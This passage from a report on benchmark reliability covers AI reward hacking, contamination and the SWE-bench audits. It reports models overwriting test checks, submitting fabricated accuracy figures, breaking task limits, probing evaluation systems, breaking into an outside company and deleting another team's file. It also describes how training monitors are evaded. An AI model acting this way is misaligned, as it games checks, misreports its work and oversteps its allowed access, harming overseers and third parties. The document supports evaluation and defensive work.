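A single flaw may be harmless, as when a model has internet access but there is no useful answer online. Several flaws together are more dangerous. SWE-bench restores its official test files before scoring, which defeats simple tampering. CAISI found that five models had each edited test files on between one and eight of 498 tasks, and none of the edits worked. But the submitted patch can still affect the test environment in other ways, and the scoring program accepts the results from that environment. BenchJack could exploit this on nearly every task.

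Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks. One agent runs an attack, another fixes the flaws it exposes, and the process repeats on the repaired version. On four benchmarks, this reduced the share of tasks open to attack from nearly 100% to less than 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer break two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, though a more capable attacker might still succeed. The team chose the four benchmarks because they lacked fatal design flaws, so the others may need rebuilding.

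BenchJack's scores show how high a model could score without doing the tasks, though most models don't try anything so thorough. One real case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's stored history of changes. If all of those count as failures, the score falls to about 61%. The model might have solved some of them without copying, so its true score lies somewhere between the two figures. Finding it would require a new run with the later history removed.

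This kind of copying happens during evaluation, so even a model that never saw the benchmark in training can do it. Stronger tests don't catch it, because the copied fix is correct.

### How training produces the habit

In the access-control experiment, training on a verifier with a gap taught a small model to pad its explanations. Programming experiments show a more drastic hack, in which the model replaces the check itself. Researchers released an open testbed in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, practises medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, but not the fact that the model can replace this function with its own, which the environment will then use. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed the model's own check but failed the real tests.

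Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of attempts. With GRPO, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, it gave a correct solution but also replaced the check. The model had learned more than a particular function name, because the researchers changed the name during evaluation.

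GRPO could reinforce hacking even when the model attempted it in only 0.09% of rollouts. With 256 rollouts per step, that rate would produce an attempt about once every four steps, or around 18 in 80 steps. A hack that succeeded when the rest of its group failed would have strongly affected the model. In some runs, the model later produced fewer correct solutions and more pure hacks, since both earned the same reward.

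The testbed gives unusually good causal evidence because it has a control. The same model, trained on the same problems without the loophole, hacked about 0% of the time. But the loophole was in every training problem and easy to use. Developers' training environments presumably have fewer such loopholes, and some developers look for them.

The evidence from released models is less direct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks, such as searching logs and processing data, that could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. One task was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, found that it did not inspect the predictive model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty file. Its written reasoning described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

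Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining. On identical tasks, V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a gap in all four families of tasks. However, the models differ in all of their training after pretraining, and V3, unlike R1-Zero, had learned from worked examples how a helpful assistant behaves. Part of the gap could therefore exist because V3's training suppressed shortcuts, not because reinforcement learning increased them in R1-Zero. Testing their common base model would help to separate these explanations. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always leave a model with a high rate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited shortcuts in 0% of cases. But some models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more shortcuts on harder versions.

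In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one setting, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but the file for one article is empty, and the model counts as gaming the task if it makes up a summary of the missing article. In two others, one test for a programming problem expects a wrong output, so the model can pass every test only by producing that output, although it is allowed to give up.

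The later model gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the three programming settings and 43% in the other five. The models' training included many programming problems, so this fits the idea that models learn the habit from the kind of tasks they train on. In the pair with the smallest increase, the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up some of the habit from them.

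Part of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them. Reinforcement learning that made a model better at using a computer would raise its rate of gaming even if its tendency to take shortcuts stayed the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not fully separate these effects. Still, the three sets of results make a fairly strong case that reinforcement learning can create a habit of gaming tasks when training rewards it, and a weaker case that it usually does so in released models.

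### How often released models cheat

METR published some of the first detailed figures on reward hacking, from its tests of an early version of o3. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 hacked in every run. METR's leading explanation is that RE-Bench showed the model the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may also have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Wang and colleagues quote a rate of more than 30% without naming RE-Bench, which makes it sound like o3's rate across all tasks.

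In July 2026, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within stated limits. All five models sometimes went outside those limits by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not part of the task, or probing the evaluation software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain.

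In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with a much wider range of results. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

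| Evaluator | Tasks | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Software (HCAST) | Hacks that METR detected | 0.7% for o3 |
| METR, 2025 | AI research (RE-Bench) | Hacks that METR detected | about 30% for o3 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Attempts, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Ordinary agent work | Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% to 62.8% |

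Cheating rates depend on how many opportunities to cheat the tasks offer, so the table's figures of 12.6% in July and 0.8% in December don't show that OpenAI reduced cheating. A model that takes half of the loopholes it meets would cheat in 1% of runs if 2% of the tasks have a loophole, and in 40% if 80% of them do. AISI's tasks also require hacking, so the model has to tell the intended attack from a forbidden one.

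The definitions also differ. The agent that deleted the file harmed someone else's work, but it did not necessarily deceive a scoring program. AISI counts failed attempts, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published capability results. CAISI's figures suggest that including failed attempts makes a large difference. Every model it tested on Cybench, a collection of 40 security challenges, tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the challenge, but none of the guesses worked. Looking up answers online did work, but CAISI found only three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3.

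Each evaluator also misses a different share of the cases. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because some cheating goes undetected. If one monitor detects 90% of cheating and another detects 50%, a model that cheats 10% of the time will appear to cheat 9% of the time under the first and 5% under the second.

Comparisons within one evaluation are more informative. Gray Swan tested its models on the same scenarios, and the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. Rates vary greatly even between Google's two models. In AISI's results, more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of training substantially influence cheating. This suggests that developers can reduce it, though a low rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

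Even a modest rate of successful cheating can ruin a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the human working time needed for tasks the model can complete about half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

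The attempts can also do harm outside the test. AISI once gave a model a task that a set-up mistake had made impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

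### Finding hacks and preventing them

Evaluators look for hacks in transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task. There are usually too many for people to read, so CAISI recommends using language models to flag suspicious runs for people to check. It suggests starting with reviewer models that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases that the reviewers miss. CAISI combined the verdicts of several models and revised its rules where the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

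METR's experience gives some idea of how much a review can miss. On one set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used two methods: checking runs with unusually high scores, and asking a language model to flag cheating. Both methods found the same two hacks. The language model found two more that the check on scores had missed, and the check on scores found one that the language model had missed. A standard formula for estimating a hidden total multiplies the numbers found by each method and divides by the overlap:

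estimated total = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

The two methods together found five hacks, so the formula suggests that about one more escaped both. The numbers are very small, and the formula assumes that the methods miss hacks independently. But a well-disguised hack is harder for both to catch, so the true number may well be higher.

Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Thaman found an explicit justification in the written reasoning for 72% of exploits, which would make the reasoning useful evidence, but more than a quarter of exploits had no such justification.

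It is often better to remove the opportunity to cheat. CAISI now runs its programming evaluations without internet access, and allows only package installation and approved sites in its cybersecurity evaluations. It also recommends preventing agents from editing the files used in scoring, removing stored histories that contain the solution, and adding checks that the agent can't see. Thaman found that simple measures of this kind cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering the share of tasks that models completed. Hidden checks may add little, though. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that extra hidden tests only slightly improved detection of hacking in programming tasks, while a language model acting as judge was very good at detecting clear cases.

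Restrictions can also block legitimate work. In one security benchmark, CAISI had told models not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability they were supposed to exploit. A human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it, so CAISI changed the rule to allow that while still forbidding published attacks. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews, but they may not change what a model does. METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, and it made almost no difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that instructions against specific exploits reduced gaming substantially in newer models but did not eliminate it. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to enforce the rules by discarding runs that break them or marking those runs as failures.

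None of this would catch the Django patches. Their transcripts would probably show a model reading the code, making a reasonable change and running the tests, with nothing for a reviewer to flag. Only a better test would reveal the mistake, but it would not have caught IQuest-Coder copying the correct fix, which is obvious from the transcript. A trustworthy score requires checking both the answers and how the model reached them.

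Developers can also use a monitor during training and penalise the hacks it finds. In the Qwen testbed, a penalty based on perfect detection kept hacking at about 0%, and the model learned to program at least as well as it did in the version without a loophole. With a monitor that was 90% accurate, the model still learned to hack in one of three runs. A language model used as the monitor caught 67% of hacks in examples collected beforehand but only about 50% during training, and the researchers saw some cases where the model being trained learned to exploit a monitor's weaknesses.

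METR had warned in 2025 that penalizing detected hacks also rewards the model for hacks the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find the loophole, then fixing the scoring code so the hack no longer earns reward. It also advises evaluators to look more carefully if obvious hacking disappears, since the models may have become harder to catch rather than stopped hacking.

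## Training on the test and training near it

A benchmark score is unreliable if the model trained on the questions, even when the scoring code is correct. Suppose a benchmark asks how many rolls are left when a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70. The answer is 26. The more closely the training data resembles this question, the less a correct answer shows about the model's ability to solve new problems.

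| Training data | Example | What a correct answer may not show |
|---|---|---|
| The item and its answer | The same question, with the answer 26 | That the model can solve the problem |
| A paraphrase | The same trays and rolls in other words | That it can do more than recognise the problem |
| Synthetic items modelled on the test | 15 boxes of 6 eggs, 50 sold | That it can find the method for itself |
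| Tasks in the same format | Other short word problems with one number as the answer | That it can handle an unfamiliar kind of question |
| General practice in the subject | School arithmetic | Very little is lost |

### From leaked answers to fair practice

If a model truly solves 60% of a benchmark and has also memorised a random 20% of the items, it will score 68%. The usual training measurements won't reveal the extra eight points because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, they look the same whether a model has become more able or has learned the test. Developers need other evidence, such as scores on new versions of the questions.

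Another way to look for contamination (benchmark items or their answers in the training data) is to show a model only part of a question and see whether it still gets the answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave several models the first 80% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right final answer on 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems, but on none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. A Llama model did so on 2.8% and 0%. AIME problems are harder, and the Llama model is probably weaker at mathematics, so the comparisons are imperfect. But the Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing factual questions, which makes it less likely that they are just good at guessing how a question ends.

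Finding test items in the training data does not prove that they raised the score. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's pretraining data included most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. The company altered 100 questions so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. The model scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorization probably contributed little. Anthropic could not make enough comparable variants of another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and left its score out.

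Searches for shared runs of text, such as DeepSeek's, miss paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that datasets derived from a benchmark can also leak its content without an exact match. Some audits therefore compare meaning as well. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a check of about six million training examples for identical text, shared runs of 13 tokens, and similar meaning. It reports that the *Tulu 3* team excluded a training dataset if it overlapped with more than 2% of the evaluation suite, which by itself still allows some overlap.

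A check that compares meaning needs a cutoff, and synthetic items fall close to it. The question about eggs shares no numbers with the one about rolls, but both require the same multiplication and subtraction. A model trained on variants of every test item will have learned all the methods in advance, so its score will overstate how well it does on problems for which nobody wrote variants. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared programming problems by their similarity to pretraining data. Models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the most similar problems than on the least similar. Some of that difference may arise because common problems are also easier.

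Practice in a benchmark's format is more common than training on its test items, and harder to object to. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training models to work in a computer's command line. It checks them for copies, near-copies and paraphrases of 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. This check can show that the training tasks don't reuse test items, but it doesn't, and isn't meant to, rule out practice in the benchmark's format.

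Researchers disagree about whether such practice is cheating. *Task Contamination* (2023) counts training examples of the task itself as contamination, because it studies whether models can do a task when given few or no examples. Vicuna, whose fine-tuning data included 33 examples of a text-comprehension task, outperformed the original LLaMA model on that task by 10.6%. Alpaca, whose data included none, outperformed LLaMA by 3.1%. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) labels training on a different split of the same dataset "possibly without contamination". *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* distinguishes related tasks from leaked items, and says that related tasks are no sign that a model was trained on the test.

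Much of this disagreement is about what the score is supposed to show. If a model has practiced on word problems, a high score on new ones is still evidence that it can solve word problems, but weaker evidence that it could do so without practice.

### How much the test items add

If training on a benchmark's test items is cheating and training on its separate training items is not, one would expect the cheating to raise the score more. With reinforcement learning, it hardly did in experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used GRPO to train one copy of each on the training split and another on the test split. They call the copy trained on the test split the oracle, and define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

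OPG = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score

with both scores measured on the test split. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (contest mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% |
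| HeadQA (medical exams) | unclear | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% |

The paper's starting score for HeadQA, 52.24%, is probably a mistake, because it is identical to the paper's result for a different experiment. For the smaller model, OPG ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. It was also about 1% or less for a Llama model and on several tests of medicine, logic and general knowledge.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer reliably distinguish further progress, because seeing the test gives a model no advantage. But the gap would also be small if the model had really learned that kind of task, and the held-out score would then be a sound estimate of its ability on such problems. The benchmarks also still distinguished between models, with the larger model scoring about nine points above the smaller one on MATH.

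The oracle's own scores make both readings less certain. It trained on the test questions but scored only 74% on MATH and 43% on DeepScaler. With five passes over the questions and five rollouts per pass, the model had at most 25 graded attempts at each question, and it never saw a worked solution. The oracle's scores are therefore a poor estimate of the upper limit, and a small OPG may partly reflect how slowly reinforcement learning exploits leaked questions. As in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, a small model in a short run stayed well below the maximum even on problems it had trained on.

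The paper compares these results with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, and finds gaps of up to 36%. But fine-tuning the larger model on the MATH test answers left it at 64.2%, below its starting score, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an effective form of fine-tuning would perform.

With only 10% of the MATH training problems, the larger model reached 73.6%, almost as high as with all of them. This suggests that the models were not learning many new methods. The larger one may mostly have become more reliable at things it could already do.

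To test how well the gains generalized, the researchers trained each model on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and 1.25 on the fourth, then lost 2.5 on the most distant. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. The decline is fairly convincing because it appears in both models. The losses are less convincing, since 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80.

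In another test, a separate model was trained on each of five levels of problem difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter models had similar averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but the one trained on the hardest problems got 64% of those problems right, while the others got between 52% and 57%. Part of that lead came from having trained on the same problems. On new problems of the same difficulty, it scored 52.5%, up from 50% before training. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more. Training on the hardest level raised its score on new hard problems from 22.5% to 47.5%, while training on the easiest raised it to 32.5%. The reported checkpoints were chosen by their scores on these new problems, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

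Finally, the team rewrote problems to include a false rule that the model had to follow. The usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to multiply 3 by 2, which gives 6. In one rewritten problem, the model had to add 3 and 2 instead, which gives 5, but it still answered 6. The larger model scored 41.2% on the rewritten problems, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. Without scores from before reinforcement learning, we cannot tell whether the training caused this weakness or failed to remove it.

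On balance, the models seem to have improved modestly at the kind of problem they practised, and less on problems that were less similar.

### Equal practice before the test

Task familiarity, meaning practice on tasks of the same kind and format as a benchmark's, distorts a comparison when one model has it and another does not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) called this problem "training on the test task" and corrected for it by giving every model the same relevant training before testing. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that this removed apparent gaps between newer and older models. The newer models had presumably owed part of their lead to task familiarity.

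It is hard to choose fair practice material. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks, such as AIME, have no official training set. Their alternative uses the benchmark's own questions, almost entirely without answers, in two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, using ordinary reinforcement learning. This teaches it the expected format.
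2. The model attempts each benchmark question 32 times. The most common answer serves as the answer key, and the model earns a reward whenever it gives that answer.

If 14 of the 32 attempts give the answer 26 and no other answer appears as often, training makes 26 more likely, whether or not it is correct. This works only when the model tends to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. On a set of medical cases, a model that skipped the first stage learned to give appendicitis as its diagnosis 99.93% of the time, because repeating the same answer always matches the majority.

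Other teams had trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for reasoning, and their reported scores averaged 27 points above the base model's. After every model had gone through the two stages, that gap almost disappeared. For a smaller Llama model, the gap between the base and a trained version on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75, mostly because the base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions and kept its lead.

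To check whether training on test questions without the answers amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves, so the training had evidently taught them something that applied to similar questions.

Their broader conclusion, that many reported gains come from task familiarity rather than better reasoning, is more debatable. The equalising step is itself reinforcement learning, with up to 300 steps in its second stage. If a base model needs that much training to catch up, the earlier training also achieved something, though perhaps something easy to reproduce. The 27-point gap also relies on scores from the original papers, and a base model that gets 0.6% on MATH-500 may mainly be failing to present its answers properly.

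Testing models after equal practice estimates what they could do with preparation, which is useful to a researcher comparing training methods. Someone who plans to use a model as it is would care more about its score without the extra training. The majority-vote method also doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs may look quite different.

### Unequal attempts and fewer refusals

Comparisons of a model before and after RLVR can mislead even when no test items have leaked. Tu and colleagues warn that some reports allow the trained model many attempts per question and the base model only one or a few. For example, a base model might have a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@16 of 60%, and its trained version a pass@16 of 55%. Comparing the trained model's pass@16 with the base model's pass@1 would show a gain of 25 points, but comparing both at pass@16 would show a loss of five.

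They re-tested several published models with the same prompts and grading program, averaging 32 single attempts per question. On the 2024 AIME, six of the seven models scored lower than their developers had reported:

| Model | Reported | Re-tested | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | 15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | 7.9 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6% | 66.5% | 6.1 |
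| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | 4.6 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% | 2.5 |
| AceReason-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | 1.3 |
| DAPO-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | −1.6 |

The contest has only 30 questions, and random variation between runs can move a score by three to five points, so only the largest differences stand out. On other benchmarks, several models did better than reported. The comparison shows that published scores depend heavily on how people test the models. It doesn't show how much of the gain from RLVR disappears, because measuring that would also require the base models' scores under the same conditions.

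A model can also raise its score by guessing instead of saying "I don't know". Suppose a model answers half of 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. After training, it still gets those 200 right, but it also guesses on the other 500 and gets 50 of them right. Its score rises from 20% to 25%, while its wrong answers increase from 300 to 750. If the benchmark scores wrong answers and refusals the same, this looks like pure improvement.

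Tu and colleagues looked for this effect on factual questions by comparing accuracy only on questions that both versions of a model had attempted. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the shared questions barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in unanswered questions, since a version trained only to imitate worked reasoning already left just 76. DeepSeek's R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than V3 (81 against 480), but it was more accurate on the shared questions (34.6% against 27.5%) and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better.

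### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

These difficulties matter most when people rely heavily on a single benchmark, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Its bug reports come from 12 open-source projects. The original SWE-bench had many unfair tasks, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of whether models could solve real software problems.

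Companies soon quoted the score in product launches and sales presentations, as Ganhotra describes. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks had errors. Epoch AI reviewers Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high but still called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI published the findings on 23 February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

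OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 82 of them, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full benchmark. It deliberately chose the tasks that were hardest for o3, so the rate is probably much lower among the other 362.

Most of the faults made tests reject correct answers. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description had not specified. Another 18.8% tested for behaviour that was missing from the description. In one example, the original fix addressed three problems in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one. A further 5.1% of tasks had other faults. SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

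Passing an unfairly strict test can be evidence that a model has seen the answer. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, although the task description never mentions the name. A programmer could fix the bug with a function called something else and still fail. Suppose a model that has never seen the official fix has a 5% chance of choosing that name, and a model that has seen it has a 60% chance. A pass then multiplies the odds of prior exposure by 12. If the probability of exposure was 50% before the test, it would rise to about 92%.

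A single pass could still be a lucky guess, or an inference from how the project names its other functions. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Training on material about later versions of Django had apparently given the model part of the answer, even if it had never been trained on the benchmark itself.

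OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and official fix when given only its identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated word for word a comment from the changed code, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the description. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks, so the examples don't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

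OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contaminated scores could make its rivals look better. That may be so, but OpenAI's evidence included its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests it described.

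OpenAI could not stop other developers from using the benchmark. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 80.8% for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would have been 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks on average, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82. Either many of those tasks could be passed honestly, or the model used information that the task descriptions left out.

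Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation but argued that they did not explain the improvement. A Claude model compared every solution with the official one and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it, while a simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed any task that either method flagged for any of the models and recalculated the scores. A fairly strict filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each SWE-bench variant examined and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

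This is good evidence that the newer model was better at fixing bugs, but weaker evidence that 93.9% accurately measured its ability. A filter for copied code could easily miss a model that had memorized one required name and written the rest itself.

The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Many had overly strict tests or incomplete instructions, while others had tests that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

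According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Other researchers therefore cannot simply remove the tasks OpenAI rejected and recalculate the scores companies have announced.

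## How evaluators keep test items out of training

Anyone can download the code behind SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro, and AI developers collect training text from the public web in bulk, so test items can enter a model's training data by accident. To prevent this, benchmark owners have tried marking their files, locking them, keeping items secret and replacing old items with new ones.

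### Marking and locking the files

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. Ordinary text never contains it, so a model developer can search the training data for the string and delete every document that has it. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and sometimes removed whole collections of documents associated with one that contained a canary string.

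A canary string keeps test items out of training only if developers look for it and copies of the items keep it. People who discuss a question on a forum or publish a model's answers usually copy the question without the string. Anthropic suggests adding canary strings to published answers as well. The string can also provide evidence after training. If a model can complete it from the first half, the training data almost certainly included it, though perhaps only from a web page about canary strings.

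Evaluators can publish the answers in encrypted form so that programs that copy web pages collect only unreadable text. They provide the key separately or alongside the answers, so a person can decrypt them quickly. Encryption does not stop someone who wants the answers, and it fails once any user posts the decrypted file.

A licence can forbid training, but the owner would have to discover the breach, usually without access to the training data. Scale AI tried a milder deterrent in SWE-bench Pro by taking the public tasks from projects under licences such as the GNU General Public License. That licence requires anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Scale AI hoped that companies would avoid such code for legal reasons, but it is unsettled whether the requirement applies to a model trained on the code. Anthropic still found some signs of memorisation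 in SWE-bench Pro, as it did in two other versions of SWE-bench. On one task from these three benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

### Keeping the items secret

Benchmark owners can also withhold items and run the test themselves. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks: 731 are public, 858 are held out, and 276 come from companies' private code. In Scale AI's first results, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and about 15% of the company tasks. Contamination could explain the difference, but the company projects could also be harder.

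ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and tests models on others that it keeps private. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model scored 94.0% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 69.2% on those of ARC-AGI-2 when the foundation tested it.

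Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep or use them. The foundation therefore calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private". It has a separate set for programs that run offline.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find and fix, because only the benchmark's owner can read the questions. Lambert gives an example of a mistake in Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of expert questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. But scientists expect oganesson to be a reactive solid, and it does not occur in nature. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of it, the first in 2002. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements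 in CritPt, a physics benchmark, because of ambiguities, missing details or typing errors.

As for saturation, Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests resist it better, though they had only four to study.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why it matters who has access to test items. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems from the public. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

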